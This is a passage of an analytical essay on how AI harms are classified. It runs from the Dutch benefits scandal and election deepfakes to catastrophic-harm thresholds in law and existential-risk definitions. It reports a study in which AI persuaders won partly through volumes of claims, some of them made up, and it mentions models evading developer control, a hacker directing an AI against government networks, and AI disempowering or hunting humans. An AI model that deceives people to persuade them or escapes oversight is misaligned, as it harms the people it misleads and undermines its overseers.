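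Families were ruined mostly by the repayment demands that followed. If officials found a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they could demand the entire benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents received such demands. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month.

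It is debatable whether this counts as AI harm. Without the model, officials would have picked different families, perhaps with less bias against foreigners, and the same rule would have ruined them. Under a gentler rule, the families the model picked would have faced an unfair inspection and repaid a small sum. The rule and the courts therefore explain how badly each family suffered, while the model helps explain which families suffered. The model contributed to the government's fall but was not the only cause.

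The Dutch state was also probably never unstable in the sense used here. It failed the affected families badly and lost much public trust, but it kept collecting taxes, a caretaker cabinet governed, and the March 2021 election took place on schedule, after which Rutte returned as prime minister. A cabinet can fall without the government losing any of its basic abilities, and this resignation was partly a sign that parliament still worked.

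Dutch staff still had to open each file, which limited how many families they could wrongly pursue in a year. That may be the most relevant detail for a town council buying software today. A system that decides cases as well as selecting them has no such limit, and a council with few lawyers may notice a pattern of errors only after it has sent thousands of letters. More capable AI could also make fewer mistakes than the Dutch model did. The danger comes from combining a confident score, given without reasons, with appeals that begin from the presumption that the score is right.

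### What elections have shown so far

Researchers found little sign that forged videos distorted the 2024 elections, though many people had expected them to. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral around the British, French and European elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and judged that half involved no intent to deceive. They argued that much of the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI.

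These studies are fairly good evidence that the tools available in 2024 did not have a large effect on national elections. They are weaker evidence about small effects, because nobody can observe how people would have voted without the fake. They provide almost no evidence about town council elections, which researchers rarely study and where a few dozen votes can decide a seat.

The American midterm elections take place on 3 November 2026, so researchers can count AI-generated political ads but cannot yet study the results. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), researchers from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, describe ads that range from realistic fakes of famous politicians to slightly enhanced pictures. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) gives a higher count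 from the same project, 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project's researchers think the new count is an underestimate because many of the ads carry no label. These figures show how common AI-generated ads have become, but not how many votes they changed.

Some deepfakes also use a candidate's real words. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad in which a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, recites posts he wrote years earlier. Strategists and experts told Reuters, which reported the story, that such ads appear to work. The article also cites a 2025 study in which deepfakes affected viewers' opinions, though this may not change how they vote.

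### Persuasion by conversation

Most of this evidence concerns pictures and videos that people view passively. The experimental results are much stronger for chatbots, which can argue with each voter individually. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Participants were not told whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

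| Persuader | Preparation | Shift beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight further hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
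| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | The same | About 10 |

AI beat the human debaters even though they included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

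The last row of the table suggests why. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed AI down and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted version made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. For a town, this is arguably the most worrying result, because hardly anyone outside the town hall can check that many claims about the local budget.

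In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This shows that the effect can extend to actions, although a pound that someone has just received is easy to give away.

Most of the effect then faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore want to hold its conversations in the last few days before a vote.

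Talking to each of a town's 5,000 voters for fourteen minutes would take about 1,170 hours. A canvasser working forty hours a week would need 29 weeks, but an AI system could hold all the conversations in one evening. The obstacle is getting people to take part. The study's participants were paid volunteers, and most voters would ignore a long chat with a stranger. If one voter in twenty agreed, the average shift across the town would be about 0.65 points on the agreement scale. That scale doesn't measure votes, and a shift of that size would probably matter only in a very close race.

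Even a successful campaign of this kind would not necessarily destabilise local government, since persuading voters is a normal part of elections. A local election fails, in the sense defined above, when the losers refuse to accept the result. This could happen if people learned that an AI system had talked to half the town, even if it had changed no votes. The experiments did not test whether such a discovery would lead losers to reject a result.

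### Whether talk of extinction distracts from local harm

Some critics argue that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from harms like these. A *Nature* editorial called warnings about existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) restates the complaint as a chain of causes and questions each link. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, that money did not necessarily lead anyone to neglect present harms. The paper grants that technology executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves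 could well be a distraction, but critics would still need to show that talk of extinction gave these executives their influence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, two with Americans only and one with both British and American participants. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

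Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but did not make them rate AI as less capable of immediate harm. The strongest support for the critics came from the second experiment, where people who read the extinction items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

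This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about present harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not rule out distraction among the people who set budgets. A voter can worry about two things at once more easily than a small government department can staff two programmes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern about AI more effectively than extinction does. If they are right, extinction does not compete very strongly for the public's attention, although the researchers work for organisations with an interest in how to mobilise people.

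To show that worrying about extinction distracts officials where it would do most damage, critics would need a case in which officials took money or staff away from something like municipal cybersecurity because of that worry. Federal cuts explain a town's weak defences far more directly than a debate about human extinction does. After the summer's attacks on water systems, the California governor's office blamed federal cuts to the cybersecurity workforce for leaving states less prepared, and lawmakers from both parties asked to restore federal funds that help states coordinate their defences.

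## Catastrophic harm and where the line is drawn

Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers set very different thresholds for catastrophic harm, from just over 50 people to about 820 million.

### Definitions in law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the federal government to assess the largest dangers to civilisation, and Willis and colleagues wrote their assessment to meet that requirement. The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. The same list of definitions includes a "catastrophic incident", which only has to cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in one area. A hurricane that flattened a coastal city could be a catastrophic incident but fall far short of a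 global catastrophe.

Three states have laws that set numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), enacted that September, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Because serious injuries count, an incident could meet the threshold without killing anyone. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

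The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires both harm above the 50-person threshold and one of three kinds of conduct, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these as if any one of them were enough.

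An earlier version of the Californian bill set the threshold at more than 100 people rather than 50, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths for "critical harm", according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also matches California's. Governor JB Pritzker signed that act in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).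 The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois delays its main duties for large developers by another year.

The European Union has no equivalent number. Its AI Act refers instead to "systemic risk", which is roughly a risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely, doing significant damage to health, safety, rights or society. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to write down and justify their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable.

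### Company and research thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for deciding which safeguards a model needs before release, counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and has since rewritten the policy more than once. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also refers to severe harm but gives no figure for it.

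Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole often set the line much higher. For its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, which is about 820 million people at today's population.

| Source | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | Global catastrophic risk | No number | No number |
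| California, New York and Illinois laws | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |
| RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | Critical harm | 100 or more dead | $1 billion |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Systemic risk | Each company sets its own criteria | Each company sets its own criteria |
| OpenAI (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
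| Anthropic (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands dead, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Severe harm | No number | No number |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2022) | Catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years | None |

The tournament's threshold of 820 million people is about 16 million times California's threshold of 50. Suppose two people agree that AI has a 20% chance of helping someone kill 5,000 people by 2036, and almost no chance of contributing to anything much larger. One of them, using California's definition, will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% or more. The other, using the tournament's definition, will put it near zero. They agree about AI, but a newspaper that printed the two figures side by side would make them appear to disagree.

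Some of this variation is reasonable because the thresholds have different uses. The state laws allow models that pose a catastrophic risk, but they require developers to publish a safety framework, assess the risk and report serious incidents. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. A low threshold is reasonable when crossing it leads mainly to paperwork. A company that might have to withhold a product will want a higher one, and researchers interested in the survival of civilisation have little use for a category that includes accidents on the scale of a bad train crash. A large developer may have to work with two thresholds at once, since California requires its published framework to cover catastrophic risk as the state defines it, even if the company defines "severe harm" differently.

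### Covid-19, and what counts as a contribution

The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. That toll is thousands of times OpenAI's threshold but about a fiftieth of the Forecasting Research Institute's. Officials applying the federal Act could reasonably count the pandemic as catastrophic, since severe global pandemics are among its examples of global catastrophic threats.

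Under the state laws, the size of such a pandemic would matter less than the model's part in it. Suppose a group releases an equally deadly virus after getting help from a frontier model. The deaths would be spread over years and continents, but a court would probably accept that they arose from a single incident because they would all trace back to one release. The dispute would be over whether the model materially contributed. If it only repeated laboratory methods that anyone could find in a textbook, the laws exclude that information from the definition. The model clearly contributed if it solved a step that the group had failed at for a year. The laws don't specify how large a contribution has to be in cases between these two.

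The earlier New York bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as narrower than California's test. Anthropic's 2023 policy was narrower still, covering only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. If the group would have succeeded anyway two years later, the case could meet California's test but arguably not Anthropic's.

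An accident could fall outside the state definitions. If scientists using a model for vaccine research accidentally released the same virus and 15 million people died, this would not legally count as a catastrophic risk, because it would involve no weapon, no crime by the model and no evasion of control.

### A software outage, and what counts as property

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to cancel appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American firms at $5.4 billion. An AI coding agent could plausibly cause a similar outage, although AI did not cause this one.

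A loss of $5.4 billion is more than five times the figure in the state laws but less than a thirtieth of $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". However, OpenAI counts any economic damage, while the states count only damage to property or loss of it. Property can be intangible, so destroyed customer records would probably qualify. Each of the three state laws either excludes lost equity value outright or leaves it doubtful whether such a loss counts as property damage. Much of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage came from interrupted business, and it is unclear whether a court would treat income an airline failed to earn as lost property. An earlier Californian text might have made such income easier to count, because it covered damage to "rights in money or property", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

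Even a very large property loss would not qualify if an agent caused it by writing bad code, because careless coding is neither an attack nor an escape from control. The same $5.4 billion loss might qualify if the agent had first broken out of its developer's control. The definition also excludes some deliberate harm, because it requires the model to act without meaningful supervision. The attacker who used Claude against Mexican government networks directed it throughout, so if that campaign had destroyed $2 billion of property, it would probably still have fallen outside the definition, although most people would regard it as the kind of harm such laws are for.

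### Small harms that add up

If criminals use AI to defraud 150,000 households of $10,000 each, the total is $1.5 billion. Whether this crosses the state threshold depends on the words "single incident". The earlier Californian bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have included one gang's campaign against all those households. Under the final wording, it is debatable whether one gang's campaign counts as a single incident, and thefts by thousands of unrelated criminals cannot be added together. Nor could the deaths be added together if a popular medical chatbot gave bad advice that killed one person in each of 60 towns.

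The narrower "single incident" wording is practical because reporting deadlines need an event with a recognisable beginning. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours. But the wording is a poor test of what is catastrophic, because it leaves out gradual harms, such as the loss of a region's tax base, however large they become.

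OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. The company concentrates on severe harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, which leaves out most harms that build up slowly. The 10% threshold counts cumulative deaths, but only within five years. A war that killed 1% of humanity a year for ten years would not count as a catastrophe, though the same number of deaths within five years would.

### How likely is too likely

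Almost any large technology has some chance of killing 51 people, so a severity threshold alone is not enough to decide whether to proceed. Safety regulators therefore set a maximum tolerable frequency for each level of severity.

American and European regulators call an airliner failure catastrophic if it would normally kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and they require each such failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in ten million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few of the people on board, and once in 100,000 for a "major" one, which might cause injuries.

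The strictest limit comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which limits each to one per billion flight hours.

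Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, has a limit worded much like the American state laws. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year, or about 0.2% over ten years. California's law also specifies 50 people and a single incident, but it uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a numerical frequency.

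Such limits are hard to apply to the highest levels of severity. If the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 500 people should have a chance of less than one in 50,000 a year. For 820 million deaths, the limit would be about one in 82 billion a year, and nobody could show that any technology met it. The Health and Safety Executive intended its figure for single industrial sites and never proposed extending it this far.

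At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. To set these thresholds, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the likelihood and impact of each harm, deciding how much likelihood to tolerate at each level of severity, and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. It also recommends that developers measure how much risk a model adds by comparing it with a suitable base case, such as what a would-be attacker could do with a search engine.

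They want outsiders to help set the thresholds, and favour "good, not perfect" thresholds now over exact ones later. Their definition of intolerable risk is much wider than the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. It includes severe inequality, violations of human rights and harm from chains of related events, so the defrauded households could count, and perhaps the failing tax base too. A first draft in November 2024 covered only dangerous capabilities that people might misuse, and the team widened it after a workshop the following month. The breadth makes the definition harder to apply, because they don't offer a standard scale of severity or definite probabilities, and they decline to draw explicit red lines.

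The EU code adopts part of this approach. A company that signs it must sort each systemic risk into tiers and decide in advance which are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company chooses how much risk to tolerate, but fixing the tiers beforehand keeps it from adjusting them to suit a particular release. This protection is limited because the code lets companies update their frameworks if they record the change and their reasons and send the new version to the EU's AI Office.

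### When nobody can measure the likelihood

Critics can object that a tolerable frequency is useless for AI because nobody knows the actual frequency. Aircraft engineers can calculate failure rates as low as one in a billion. For example, if two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. There is no comparable failure rate for a model's tendency to deceive its developer, and no good reason to assume that two safeguards against a capable model would fail independently.

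In its 2022 Act, Congress required the government to explain what limits its assessment of each risk and to forecast whether global catastrophic risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. Willis and colleagues estimated that a supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years, but they called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and could not determine with any confidence how much the risk would change. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century, which also depends on human decisions, range from negligible to more than 80%. If the limit for tolerable risk fell within that range, the estimates could not show whether the risk exceeded it. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

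One way to build in a margin of safety is to apply the limit to the pessimistic end of the range of risk estimates. If the limit is one in 1,000 and estimates run from one in 100,000 to one in 50, the developer has to add safeguards or gather evidence until even the highest estimate falls below one in 1,000. This makes the developer responsible for reducing the uncertainty, which it is best able to do. But somebody can always produce a higher estimate, and if research can't narrow the range, the limit becomes a ban.

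Another reply is to replace likelihood with something developers can measure, usually a capability. A company can test whether beginners with a model complete more steps towards a weapon than beginners without it, and require stronger safeguards if they do. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. A company that sets such a threshold still decides how much risk to tolerate, but it doesn't state a number that others could challenge.

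Aviation regulators accept that engineers can't reliably estimate how often flight software will fail. Instead of asking for a probability, they require more rigorous development and testing the worse the consequences of an error would be. Aviation has some of the strictest numerical safety limits in the world, yet it manages one of its most important risks without a number. This is good evidence that regulators can act on severity when likelihood is unknown. The approach is harder to apply to AI because developers train models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Inspectors can trace each part of flight software back to a detailed requirement, but nobody yet has an equally trusted way to inspect a trained model.

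## Existential harm and what makes it different

A harm is existential if humanity can never recover from it. A pandemic that killed a billion people would exceed even the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 820 million deaths, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. A change that permanently ended human control over the future could be existential even if it killed nobody.

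### Three outcomes and two definitions

Researchers usually count three outcomes as existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines each by what humanity loses. Extinction means no living human remains. Collapse without recovery means people survive but permanently lose the ability to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people lose their influence over civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they live in comfort.

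*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes existential catastrophes as ways of getting locked into a bad set of futures. Its first two types are also extinction and unrecoverable collapse, but its third is "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value. Dystopia overlaps with disempowerment but is not the same. A permanent human dictatorship could be dystopian even though the dictators would still have influence, and a disempowered population might live very pleasantly.

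The most cited definition is Bostrom's, from 2013, which says that an existential risk threatens either to end Earth's intelligent life prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord does not mean to exclude animals or any beings that might succeed our species.

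The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent and explains why Bostrom's wording is so careful. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe. If our descendants evolved into another species or moved to another planet, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* from Earth would not in itself be a loss. Greaves also allows that machines could replace people without an existential catastrophe, provided that they had the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make humans matter. Many people would reject this last claim, and caring about humans in particular is one reason to do so.

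Some critics object to what the concept leaves out. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition, because its perpetrators try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the world. Genocide irreversibly destroys a people's future, but humanity as a whole has survived every genocide so far, so the argument is strongest for a perpetrator who could impose the same programme on the entire world. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object more broadly. According to Beard and Hobson's (2024) summary in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they call the field's original approach "techno-utopian", elitist and limited in method, and want researchers to be open about their commitments. Those commitments affect what counts as a loss of "potential". Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in settling the galaxy will see a future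 of contented farming villages as a drastic loss, though someone who likes village life may not.

### Judging before or after the event

Greaves asks whether to judge an event by its actual results or by what people could reasonably have expected beforehand. On the first approach, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Helping a stranger across the road could then count as one, if the delay changed which children were later conceived and one of them founded a permanent world dictatorship. Greaves thinks this is strange but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and refusing to help might just as easily have produced the dictator. A more practical problem is that nobody could be certain, in the first years of a dictatorship, whether it was an existential catastrophe or a terrible period that would eventually end.

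Judged beforehand, what counts is expected value, the average of the possible futures' values weighted by their probabilities. Greaves's preferred definition makes an event C an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)].

E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is what it would be if C happened, and E_X(V) is what it would be if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. The fraction α has to be large. Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%.

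For example, suppose extinction has a value of 0, a lasting dictatorship 5 and a flourishing future 100, and the future's expected value is currently 80. A dictatorship then takes over the world, with a 1% chance that people will overthrow it and restore the earlier prospects. The expected value falls to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 80 = 5.75, a loss of about 93%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe for either value of α.

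The phrase "if C happened" refers to what C would cause, not what it would reveal. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, although only its inner circle knows this. When the secret leaks, everyone else expects a much worse future, but the catastrophe was the takeover, because the leak itself has not made the future any worse.

Bostrom and Ord define catastrophe by lost potential, but Greaves concludes that the sensible reading of "potential" is expected value. If it meant the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would count as no loss, because a flourishing future remains possible. If it meant how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, the definition would leave out many of the disasters that worry people, which would happen because humanity did not act wisely. Greaves's conclusion seems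 right, though the numbers in an expected value calculation can look more objective than they are. Someone who valued the dictatorship at 30 instead of 5 would get a loss of 62%, which is existential at an α of 50% but not at 90%.

A definition based on lost expected value can also include harms that are not permanent. Greaves describes a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than would otherwise ever live after the year 2200, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could equal that of extinction. Greaves suggests requiring permanence to exclude such cases, as Bostrom's definition already does.

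### Recovery, comfort, dictatorship and delegation

Suppose that 90% of people, about 7.4 billion, die and civilisation recovers after 500 years. That is far more deaths than in any disaster in history, but in hindsight the event was not existential. If humanity goes on to last a million years, the dark period takes up 0.05% of that time. But if the evidence at the time gave the survivors only a 5% chance of rebuilding, the expected loss was 95%, and the event counted as an existential catastrophe when judged then, even though civilisation later recovered. For recovery, Sienicki and Sienicki require only enough capacity for a viable human future, not the return of the old institutions or technologies.

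In another case, people are well fed and rarely ill, but machines run everything and parliaments still meet without their votes changing anything. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this permanent disempowerment if people had no realistic way to regain influence, and they accept that calling it existential involves a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter. On Greaves's definition, whether the loss is existential depends on how good the lives are and how much self-government is worth in itself. Someone who cares only about well-being might see little loss, but even they should worry about whether the comfort will last, since nobody could correct the machines if they began to treat people badly. If self-government is a large part of a good future, the loss is existential even while people are comfortable.

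A world dictatorship of unknown duration counts as an existential catastrophe when judged in advance if the chance of escape is small enough, but in hindsight only if nobody ever escapes. If rebels overthrow it after three centuries, Greaves would allow historians to say that an existential catastrophe was followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an equally large change for the better. This description preserves the reason people had to accept almost any sacrifice to resist the takeover, though it sounds paradoxical.

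People who freely hand authority to AI systems are not disempowered, however much they delegate, as long as they could take it back. A city that lets software run its power grid can keep engineers who know how to run it by hand, a second supplier, and a council with the authority to cancel the contract. But if the last engineers had retired, so that cancelling the contract would leave the hospitals without power for a year, the council would keep the right to take control and lose most of its practical ability to do so. That loss would still not be permanent, because the city could train new engineers. A series of reasonable decisions can move such arrangements towards permanent disempowerment, so people need to check now and then that they can still reverse them.

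### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

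A war that killed 99% of the 8.2 billion people alive would kill about 8.1 billion, and killing everyone would add only 82 million deaths. Counting deaths alone, most people are right that the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit was thinking of the people who would live later if some survived. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the survivors rebuilt a population of one billion and each person lived for a century, 10 trillion people would live in the next million years, over a thousand times the number killed in the war.

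Parfit noted that people with quite different values could agree that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people. Utilitarians would count the future happiness that extinction would prevent. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would mourn the science, art and moral progress that later centuries would have produced. Both arguments depend on the surviving 1% recovering. If they were bound to die out within fifty years, the two wars would be almost equally bad.

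One reply is the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The 10 trillion people who never exist are therefore not harmed. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, and the difference between the two wars shrinks to roughly the 82 million additional deaths.

This reply matches what most people feel, since few grieve for the children that strangers decided not to have. But Parfit identified a serious problem with it. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations they change who exists. If today's governments exhausted the soil, people living in 2300 could not complain that they would have been better off under a wiser policy, because under that policy other people would have been born instead. On a strict person-affecting view, it is therefore hard to explain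 what is wrong with ruining the distant future, or with a dictatorship under which later generations have lives that are poor but still worth living. Philosophers have proposed more complicated versions of the view to avoid this problem, but they disagree about whether any succeeds.

Another objection is that the far future is too uncertain to carry so much weight. A common response is to give lives less weight the further in the future they are, as economists often do with money. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a billion deaths in 400 years would matter about as much as three deaths today, which is hard to believe. Parfit argued that people should discount predictions for being less likely to come true, not for being about a later date.

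Discounting future lives by the chance that they never happen can still greatly shrink the gap Parfit saw between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction every century, it would last about nine more centuries on average. With a billion people in each century, extinction now would prevent about nine billion lives, close to the 8.1 billion deaths in the war that kills 99%. Parfit's conclusion therefore depends on a good chance that the risk of extinction falls to a low level and stays there. The future might also be bad. Greaves notes that people may doubt that early extinction would be bad at all if they give strong priority to reducing suffering, or if they think humans do more harm to animals than good to one another.

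These disputes matter less for AI policy than they may seem to. A person who rejects everything Parfit said about future generations still has strong reason to prevent extinction within the next ten years, because it would kill the 8.2 billion people alive today. The disputes do affect how much more effort preventing extinction deserves than preventing a disaster that kills most people and leaves the rest able to rebuild.

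### What a claim of extinction has to add

Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to describe a plausible way for it to kill a great many people, as they would for a catastrophe, and also explain why nobody would survive. A process that killed 99.9999% of humanity would leave about 8,200 people alive, including islanders, the crews of ships and Antarctic stations, and farmers who had never relied on an electricity grid. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people are scattered across the world, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt after their institutions have gone.

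Many causes of mass death also weaken as they proceed. An infection spreads less easily once the survivors live far apart, and a war tends to stop when the armies run out of supplies. An argument for extinction must therefore identify a cause that persists after civilisation has fallen. One candidate is a lasting change to the environment that makes it impossible to grow food anywhere. Another is an actor that keeps searching for survivors, as an AI might, unlike a volcano or an ordinary virus. Such an actor would have to keep its own power and machinery running without the human economy, which is one of several physical obstacles that affect how long extinction would take. If the survivors could no longer have children, humanity would not yet be extinct, but it would probably die out with them unless remaining technology could help.

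Stix and colleagues observe that accounts of extinction from lost control are hard to explain clearly because they rest on many unknowns, and that there may not be many ways to reach such an outcome. People who fear extinction often answer that a chess beginner cannot say how a grandmaster will win, but can safely predict losing. The analogy supports the claim that AI could defeat people by methods they did not foresee, but it gives less support to the claim that extinction is achievable, because everyone already knows that checkmate is possible.

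Anyone who claims that civilization would collapse and never recover still needs to explain why survivors with books, tools and usable ruins would never rebuild. A claim that humanity would be permanently disempowered likewise needs an explanation of why every future attempt to regain control would fail.

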